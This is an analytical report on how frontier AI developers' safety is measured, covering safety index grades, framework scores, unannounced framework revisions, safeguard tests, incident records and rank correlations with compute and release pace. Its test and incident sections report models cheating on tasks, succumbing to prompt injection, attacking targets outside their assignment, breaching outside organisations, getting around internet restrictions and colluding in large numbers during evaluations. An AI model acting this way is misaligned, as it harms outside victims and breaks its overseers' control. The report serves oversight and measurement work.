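| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | −0.07 |
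| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | – |

The letter grades make some small changes look larger. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The order of the top three has stayed the same in all three editions, but the scores of lower-ranked companies are much less stable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year. Its safety practices probably did not improve and then worsen that quickly, so changes in the evidence, the indicators or the reviewers' judgment seem more likely causes. The 2026 edition added two indicators, for major safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer.

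Spearman's method of correcting a correlation for measurement error requires an estimate of how much the reviewers disagree. Only the Institute can calculate this, because it keeps individual grades confidential. The gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral is hard to attribute to chance, but Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 apart, which is almost certainly not a meaningful difference.

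### Whether the Index grades practice or openness

The "current harms" domain is the closest to practice because it covers models' safety test results, companies' incident records and their handling of military work. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- in this domain and Meta received a D-, although Meta scores higher than both overall. Reviewers cited a $375m jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and they criticised xAI after reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of others, including minors. These harms are serious, but they are weak evidence about whether a company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon.

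The other domains rely more on documents. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that discloses little from one that does little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. A developer that tested its models thoroughly and published nothing would probably fail risk assessment.

Information sharing counts for a sixth of the overall score, and leaving it out changes little. Without it, averages calculated from the letter grades would fall from 2.55 to 2.40 for Anthropic and from 2.10 to 1.98 for OpenAI, and the top four would keep their order. Disclosure has a larger indirect effect because it gives reviewers evidence for every other domain. Returning the Institute's survey is also a scored indicator, and in 2026 xAI failed to return it for the first time since the Index began. xAI lost credit for engagement and reviewers had less to assess in other domains,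 so part of its 0.52-point fall may reflect the missing survey rather than worse practice.

The Future of Life Institute is independent of the companies, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the Institute published with the results. A severe panel lowers every company's grade, which affects the claim that no company deserves more than a C+ much more than it affects the ranking.

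Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said that its business customers decide how to deploy its models and can add their own controls. This argument is reasonable for customers such as banks and hospitals, but weak for malicious users, who can leave the controls out.

The Index also overlaps with other measures because it includes serious incidents and outside testing before release. Some agreement between a company's score and its incident record is therefore built in. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was affecting internal discussions at the companies. If so, later scores could be less reliable, because companies may try to raise their scores without becoming safer (Goodhart's law).

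### Scores for safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded only documents. They work for or with SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published since a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment, and a promise that the company "will" act scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" acting.

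Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. The standard is demanding, but a company that copied its competitors' best treatment of each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could score much higher without devising anything new. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A clear limit would be the most direct public evidence of how much risk a developer takes.

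The ranking depends on what the raters assess. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, including on how Meta models threats. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Index also places Google DeepMind higher.

Stelling and colleagues recognise that a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. On cybersecurity tests, Grok 4 exceeded the capability thresholds in a draft of the framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published in August.

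The Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so agreement between these scores and the Index's framework grades is weaker confirmation than it appears. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

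### Revisions that companies don't announce

A framework score goes out of date when the company rewrites the document. The 34% for Anthropic refers to a version that it replaced in February 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies and asked what a reader would learn from each company's own account of the changes:

silent revision rate = material changes the account does not identify ÷ all material changes

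A change is material if it alters, for example, the scope of a commitment, its trigger or how binding it is. The lenient measure counts a material change as silent if the developer's account of the revision omits it. The strict measure also counts changes that the account only partly identifies, by mentioning just the general type of commitment or leaving out the direction of the change. OpenAI's account clearly identified 18 of the 42 material changes in its revision, partly identified 14 and omitted 10, so the strict rate is 24 ÷ 42 = 57% and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42 = 24%. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

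Google DeepMind defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped the number and referred only to historical rates, but when announcing it, the company said it had sharpened its definitions. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of these changes and 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

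The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of them count as strengthening, weakened commitments make up about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also gives every change equal weight, so dropping a pledge to pause training counts the same as narrowing a minor reporting duty.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the first classification and all the repeat checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since 58 of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's largest revision were classified as silent on the strict measure. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether companies meant to conceal anything.

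The Index's reviewers also found it hard to grade a document that kept changing. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the two latest editions, although the company had weakened its pledge to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought this change had undermined frameworks "across the board". The new framework is more detailed, which seems to have raised the grade more than the weaker pledge lowered it.

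A company with a weak framework that never changes would score poorly in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, and Zhu would find no silent revisions. Neither result would show whether the company's staff follow the framework.

### Tests of safeguards and unsanctioned behaviour

Tests are closer to practice because they record what a model does. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in late 2026, with results for 78 models on up to 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The rates below come from Gray Swan itself, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

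| Test | Model (developer) | Rate, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 2.3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google DeepMind) | 2.5% |
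| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

Google DeepMind has the table's best results on prompt injection and its worst on cheating, but these results come from different models. Its Gemini 4 Neon cheats about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's ranking therefore depends on which of its models an analyst chooses as well as on the test. The most widely used model may be better than the newest for comparing developers' caution, because it reaches more people.

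The rates also describe different amounts of effort by the attacker. Gray Swan's tests of protection against chemical and biological misuse measure the chance that a safeguard fails in one attempt. For chemical misuse, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.986^50) of breaking Astra's safeguards at least once and a 95% chance of breaking Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and developers can block persistent users, but two models that look similarly safe after one attempt may differ a great deal after 50, and both may be unsafe after 500. In an earlier competition held with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) recorded about 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a success rate of only 3.4%.

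Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and says it pays for its public evaluations itself. But it is not entirely separate from the companies it tests. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's Nemotron did worse on prompt injection than any other model. The overlap was greater in a public prompt injection competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and five others work at the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Involving rivals and governments makes it harder to bias a test towards one company, but the developers might still collectively prefer tests that none of them fails badly.

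In a simulation run by the UK institute itself, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off, so the result is closer to a measure of hazard than of residual risk. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour between versions, the two tests may measure different things, or the later model may behave better because it recognises tests more often.

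### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached external systems during testing. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents became known in very different ways.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find it.

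Anthropic itself announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer and that another agent had got around restrictions on internet access during training.

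These incidents are direct evidence that the companies' methods of isolating their models failed. They happened during testing and training, so a record of public releases would not include them. The Index did not include them either. At least one of Anthropic's breaches happened before the Index's evidence cutoff of 3 June, but reviewers could not take it into account because nobody had announced it. Anthropic received a B- for current harms, the highest grade in that domain.

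### Why a careful company can have a longer incident record

The number of incidents on a company's public record depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose company A has 10 incidents in a year, detects eight and reports all eight. Company B has 40, detects 10 and reports five. A reports more incidents, although B had four times as many. Trends can mislead in the same way. If B halves its incidents to 20 and triples its detection rate from 25% to 75%, it will detect 15 instead of 10. Even if it reports every incident it detects in both years, its record will show a 50% increase although the company became safer.

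Comparing incident counts also requires knowing how much each developer runs its agents. A developer that runs thousands of agents in cybersecurity evaluations has more opportunities for an escape than one that runs none, and the second developer may not know what its models would do. Incidents per million hours of agent activity would be a fairer comparison, but companies generally don't publish those hours.

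Laws that require companies to report serious incidents can raise the share disclosed, but they can't make a company report something it never noticed. Incidents that outsiders discover can help estimate how many the company missed, because finding them doesn't depend on its own monitoring. If outsiders discover five incidents at a company and it had already detected three of them, its detection rate is roughly 60%. If it has detected 12 incidents in all, the true number is about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. This estimate is probably too low, since conspicuous incidents are likely to be easier for both sides to find. The public record for 2026 is far too small for this calculation, though the Hugging Face attack would count as an incident that the victim found first.

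Until such data exist, an analyst can learn more about a company from the details of one incident than from a count of incidents. Useful details include how long the failure lasted, who discovered it, how soon the company told the victim and whether the same failure happened again. A company that has no reported incidents but does little monitoring should get no credit for its clean record.

### Outsiders with inside access

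METR's study of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn from internal records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, not stealing the answers. Hugging Face probably could not have established this from what it could see of the attack. But METR examined one incident at one company, after the victim had noticed it, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen or to compare OpenAI with its rivals.

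Evaluators who work full-time inside a company could detect incidents that outsiders would miss. On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators at AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). By early December OpenAI had agreed to admit at least some evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that provides for outside auditors but is unenforceable in court.

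The value of these arrangements will depend on terms that companies could easily weaken. The Index's reviewers found that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the independence of existing outside tests. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. An embedded evaluator could examine a model before that period, but would need access to unreleased models and the right to publish without the company's approval. The first companies to admit evaluators on those terms would probably report more incidents than the rest, so a simple count would make them look more dangerous.

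Illinois's law SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could determine whether a company follows its framework, which neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Index's reviewers can do. The reviewers warn that audits will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously. Even rigorous enforcement would not expose earlier silent revisions to a framework, because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who works from the current text accepts them as the baseline. A company that promised to test a model every three months, quietly changed this to every year and then tested once a year would pass. Auditors could avoid this by comparing each framework with its earlier versions.

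No measure yet covers the practices of all frontier developers on equal terms. At its recent pace, OpenAI alone would release four or five more top models during 2027, before the Illinois audits begin.

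## How the indicators compare with independent measures across companies

Analysts can now compare rough figures for developers' compute and release pace with ratings, tests and incident records. However, no published study appears to correlate compute, staffing or release pace with any of these measures across AI developers. A few studies make related comparisons between large and small companies, old and new models, or usage and incidents.

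### The nearest published comparisons

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which use far more compute for AI, were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI shared last place with 14. Scale therefore doesn't guarantee openness, and Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. They compared groups of companies by openness, business model, country and regulation, but not by compute or release pace, and they measured disclosure rather than safety.

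Transparency scores differed little by company size in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Models from large commercial companies averaged 27.6 points and those from smaller providers averaged 25.3. Scores varied more among the smaller providers, partly because some of them only adapt another company's model and don't repeat what that company disclosed about its data or compute.

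*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports how often 72 models broke safety rules when controlling a robot that looks after patients. Newer models tended to break the rules less often (the correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61). Violation rates fell consistently for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, but less consistently for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from the same company share methods and staff, so results for 72 models provide much less evidence about companies than results for 72 companies would.

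That study used release dates rather than release pace, but the two are related. A developer's top model is 30 days old on average if the developer replaces it every 60 days, and 180 days old if it does so every 360 days. If newer models are safer, the developer that releases more often will look better on most test days, even if both developers are equally careful.

Papers disagree about what rising incident totals mean. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that documented AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the increase as a sign that deployment is outpacing efforts to make AI safe. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents. If usage tripled in a year while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would fall by almost half. That paper's incident index is very noisy because it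 combines actual harms, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits. Both comparisons cover the whole industry, so they can't show whether the fastest developers have the most incidents.

Simulations can't fill this gap. In Dave and colleagues' simulated AI market, raising the safety share of a company's budget from 10% to 30% lowers its chance of an incident by about 35%, other things being equal. But this result follows directly from a formula that they chose and present as an assumption.

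### A rank correlation for the nine companies

The calculation below, made for this report as an illustration only, compares each company's score in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index with the number of flagship models it released in the year to 3 June 2026, the day the Index stopped collecting evidence. As in the earlier release table, a flagship is a new top model for general use. The count includes Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek's V4 but not xAI's Grok 4.5, although the exact release dates of all three are uncertain.

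Companies with the same number of releases each get the average of the ranks they occupy. For example, OpenAI and Z.ai tie for second and third place, so each gets a rank of 2.5.

| Company | Index score | Index rank | Releases | Release rank | Difference squared (d²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
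| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 20.25 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. The squared differences add up to 53, so ρ = 1 − 318 ÷ 720 = 0.56. This formula is exact only without ties. Calculating an ordinary correlation between the ranks, which allows for ties, gives 0.55.

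The companies that released more models tended to have better safety ratings, with a correlation of 0.55. An analyst would expect the opposite if a fast pace indicated risk-taking and the Index measured caution. But with nine companies, a correlation has to reach 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, so this one could easily be due to chance. Moving any one of the three uncertain models across the cutoff date changes the correlation to between 0.51 and 0.63.

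Counting minor releases can change the correlation much more. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex leaves it at 0.55, because OpenAI and Anthropic swap places near the top. But Alibaba and Mistral also publish many small and specialised models. If including these gave Alibaba ten releases and Mistral eight, the correlation would fall to −0.12, although no company had changed its behaviour.

### Adding compute

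Company accounts cover different things and can't be ranked, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of the nine companies in a common unit, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates cover the compute each developer used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers, regardless of who owned the chips.

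| Company | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that its estimates are often based on electrical power or spending, and that its uncertainty ranges involve some guesswork. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each parent company's compute goes to its AI laboratory.

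There are no comparable estimates for the other four companies, but Z.ai and Mistral almost certainly used less than xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Mistral's first site, which NVIDIA describes as a 44-megawatt data centre, would provide about 40,000 H100 equivalents if it got as much computing capacity per megawatt as OpenAI. Mistral says production there started in February 2026, so it may have had even less in December, unless it rented a lot elsewhere. Alibaba and DeepSeek have to be left out, and Alibaba in particular could have used more than xAI.

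| Index score compared with | Companies | Correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases | 9 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Flagship releases, without xAI | 8 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Compute, companies with estimates | 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Compute, with Z.ai and Mistral added | 7 | 0.79 or 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Compute, with Z.ai and Mistral but without xAI | 6 | 0.77 or 0.83 | 0.89 |

The last two rows give two results because it isn't clear whether Z.ai or Mistral used more compute. With seven companies, the correlation is just significant, but not when xAI is dropped. Among the five companies with estimates, only perfect agreement would be significant.

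Epoch AI's headcounts for Google and OpenAI are not directly comparable. Its *AI companies* says the Google figures cover only the main AI division, while the OpenAI figures include support staff whose counterparts at Google may work elsewhere in the company. Ranking the two by headcount would therefore partly measure where each company places support staff, such as those in legal and sales.

### Large developers with good ratings

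Companies with more compute tend to get better grades on the Index, but that doesn't mean they create less risk. A company that can pay for more than a million chips can also pay for safety researchers, outside testers and people to write long reports, all of which can improve its grade. The Index mostly grades these efforts, while compute is a rough guide to the hazard they have to control. A company with a high hazard can therefore get a good grade if its practices are comparatively good.

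xAI shows that money isn't enough. It used about a third as much compute as OpenAI and probably far more than Mistral or Z.ai, yet it received an F. The Future of Life Institute found that nothing in xAI's procedures connects a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about deployment. Writing such a rule would cost almost nothing compared with running 615,000 H100 equivalents, so a lack of resources can't explain its absence.

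Mistral has the lowest score and very little compute. According to the Institute, its leaders have consistently played down the risks of frontier AI, and it has no published safety framework. But a poor grade may mean less danger at Mistral than at xAI. If hazard were proportional to compute, xAI's would be about 15 times Mistral's. Mistral's safeguards would then have to fail 77% of the time to produce the same residual risk as xAI's failing 5% of the time. In reality, hazard also depends on how well a company uses its compute, and Mistral's published weights make safeguards easier to remove. Even so, xAI's combination of large compute and poor practices looks more worrying than Mistral's last place.

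### Confounds

Size is the most obvious explanation for any agreement between these measures. To check whether it explains the link between releases and ratings, an analyst can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part that both share with compute:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

For the seven companies with at least an approximate compute rank, the correlation between ratings and releases is 0.68. If Z.ai and Mistral are ranked equal on compute, the correlation with compute is 0.83 for ratings and 0.35 for releases. Controlling for compute, the correlation between ratings and releases is 0.74, so compute does not explain the link in this small sample. However, the 0.74 is not significant, because with seven companies and one control a correlation must reach about 0.81. Compute is also only one measure of size.

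A company's size is hard to separate from the capability of its models. A developer of very capable models has more reason to run tests for dangerous abilities, which the Index credits. The choice of companies also limits the comparison. The Institute included at least one company from each of three continents and selected partly by position on Arena, a public ranking of AI models, so companies with weak models are mostly missing. Adding smaller but very transparent companies such as Writer and AI21 Labs could weaken or even reverse the correlation with compute.

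Differences between countries could also explain much of the pattern. The five companies with US owners average 1.78 on the Index, and the other four average 0.64. All five compute estimates are for US-based developers, mainly because Epoch AI's researchers know that part of the industry better. Adding Z.ai and Mistral to the comparison therefore introduces a difference in country as well as in compute. The Institute says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

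European regulation doesn't seem to have had a similar effect on transparency. In *MÖVE*, US models averaged 28.4 points, while European and Chinese models both averaged 25.6, although there were only five Chinese models. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but companies that already disclosed a lot may have been more willing to sign.

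Country and openness are hard to separate among these nine companies. The four outside the US are known for publishing the weights of many of their models, while most of the US companies' best models are available only on computers the developers control. Wan and colleagues had a more varied sample and found that openness about weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Among the companies that published weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

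Openness also affects hazard in two opposing ways. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore had some time to prepare for such abilities, but nobody can withdraw the model if their preparation is inadequate.

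In Wan and colleagues' study, companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more transparent, perhaps because corporate buyers ask for documentation before they sign a contract. A consumer chatbot reaches more people, so it probably generates more complaints and lawsuits even if it is no more dangerous per user. Differences in disclosures or incident totals between the two kinds of company may therefore reflect who their customers are rather than how cautious the companies are.

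Incidents can also affect release pace. Suppose a company releases a model every two months until one causes a serious incident, then pauses for four months. It ends the year with fewer releases than a competitor that kept the two-month pace and had no incident, so an analyst comparing yearly totals would conclude that slower companies have more incidents. Most of the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed came after June 2026 and had little effect on the release counts above, but they would affect the following year's counts.

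Spending on safety can mislead in the same way. In one version of the simulation by Dave and colleagues, a company that has a critical incident moves about 12% of its budget from research to safety, then smaller amounts in the following months. Safety spending reduces incidents in this simulation, but an analyst who looked only at the months after an incident would find high spending at the companies that had just had one.

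### Why nine companies are too few

A short calculation shows how little a comparison of nine companies can establish. Statisticians usually convert a correlation r to a scale on which its random error is roughly the same whatever its size:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

With nine companies, the standard error of z is 1 ÷ √6 = 0.41, so a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its z is at least 1.96 × 0.41 = 0.80 from zero. A true correlation of 0.6, which is strong for a social measurement, has a z of 0.69, and a study of nine companies would have about a 40% chance of detecting it. If measurement error weakens the correlation to 0.33, as in the example near the beginning of this report, the chance falls to about 13%.

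Only a true correlation of about 0.82 or more would give the study an 80% chance of success. The same method gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.89 for the observed correlation of 0.55 between ratings and releases. That range includes a slightly negative relationship, none at all and a very strong positive one. (The method is approximate for ranks and small samples, but more exact calculations would not rescue the comparison.)

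Better compute estimates or more careful release counts would reduce measurement error but wouldn't enlarge the sample. Analysts could add smaller developers, but most of those don't build frontier models, and the relationship between pace and risk may differ for them.

### A better test

Following the same companies over time would provide more evidence and remove some of the confounds. A company's country stays the same and its business model usually changes slowly, so neither can easily explain why its score rose or fell. If the Institute published two editions a year for four years, nine companies would each have eight scores, for a total of 63 changes between consecutive editions. If those changes were independent, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35.

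Changes in the companies' scores wouldn't be fully independent of each other, because a new law or a stricter reviewer can affect every company at once. Analysts could partly correct for this by subtracting the average change in each edition. They would also need scores that are comparable between editions. The Institute added two indicators in 2026, so it would have to publish a score without them.

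In the ranking above, companies with more compute had better ratings, but a company's transparency score can fall as its compute grows. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its score in the transparency index fell by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and its score fell by 5 points. Wan and colleagues changed many of the index's indicators in 2025, so the falls don't prove that growth made either company more secretive, but they show why comparing companies can't predict what will happen as one of them grows.

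Analysts should record the indicators before they know the outcomes. Otherwise they may revise a doubtful compute estimate or reclassify a release because of what happened next. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, so this would be possible for hiring. An analyst could calculate the share of openings for safety work each month, then compare it with outside test results over the next six months. Job openings aren't the same as staff, and a company may advertise the same job several times, but nobody could alter the record after an incident.

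Analysts also need to fix their definitions in advance. With three indicators, three outcomes and two ways of counting releases or staff, they could run up to 18 tests. Even if none of the relationships were real, 18 independent tests would have a 60% chance (1 − 0.95^18) of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. The compute comparison with seven companies is somewhat suspect because it was one of several calculations and is significant only when xAI is included.

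Data on outcomes should come from someone other than the developer, such as incidents that victims or other outsiders discovered and failure rates on private tests. A developer's own incident reports can only supplement these, since they also depend on how hard the developer looks for failures. For the indicators, Chan and colleagues think outsiders could begin with public estimates of how developers divide their compute. If developers reported the exact figures confidentially, a regulator could test, without publishing any company's data, whether the share of compute used for safety predicts later failures.

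Comparing individual releases instead of companies would produce results sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together released 13 flagship models in the first eleven months of 2026. For each one, researchers could record the time since the previous model, how long outsiders had to test the final version, and its failure rate on the same private tests. Three years at that pace would provide about 43 releases, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.42 if each release counted as independent evidence. Successive models share training methods and safeguards, so the actual chance would be lower. The study would also need to account for newer models generally being safer, and to retest older models whenever the tests changed.
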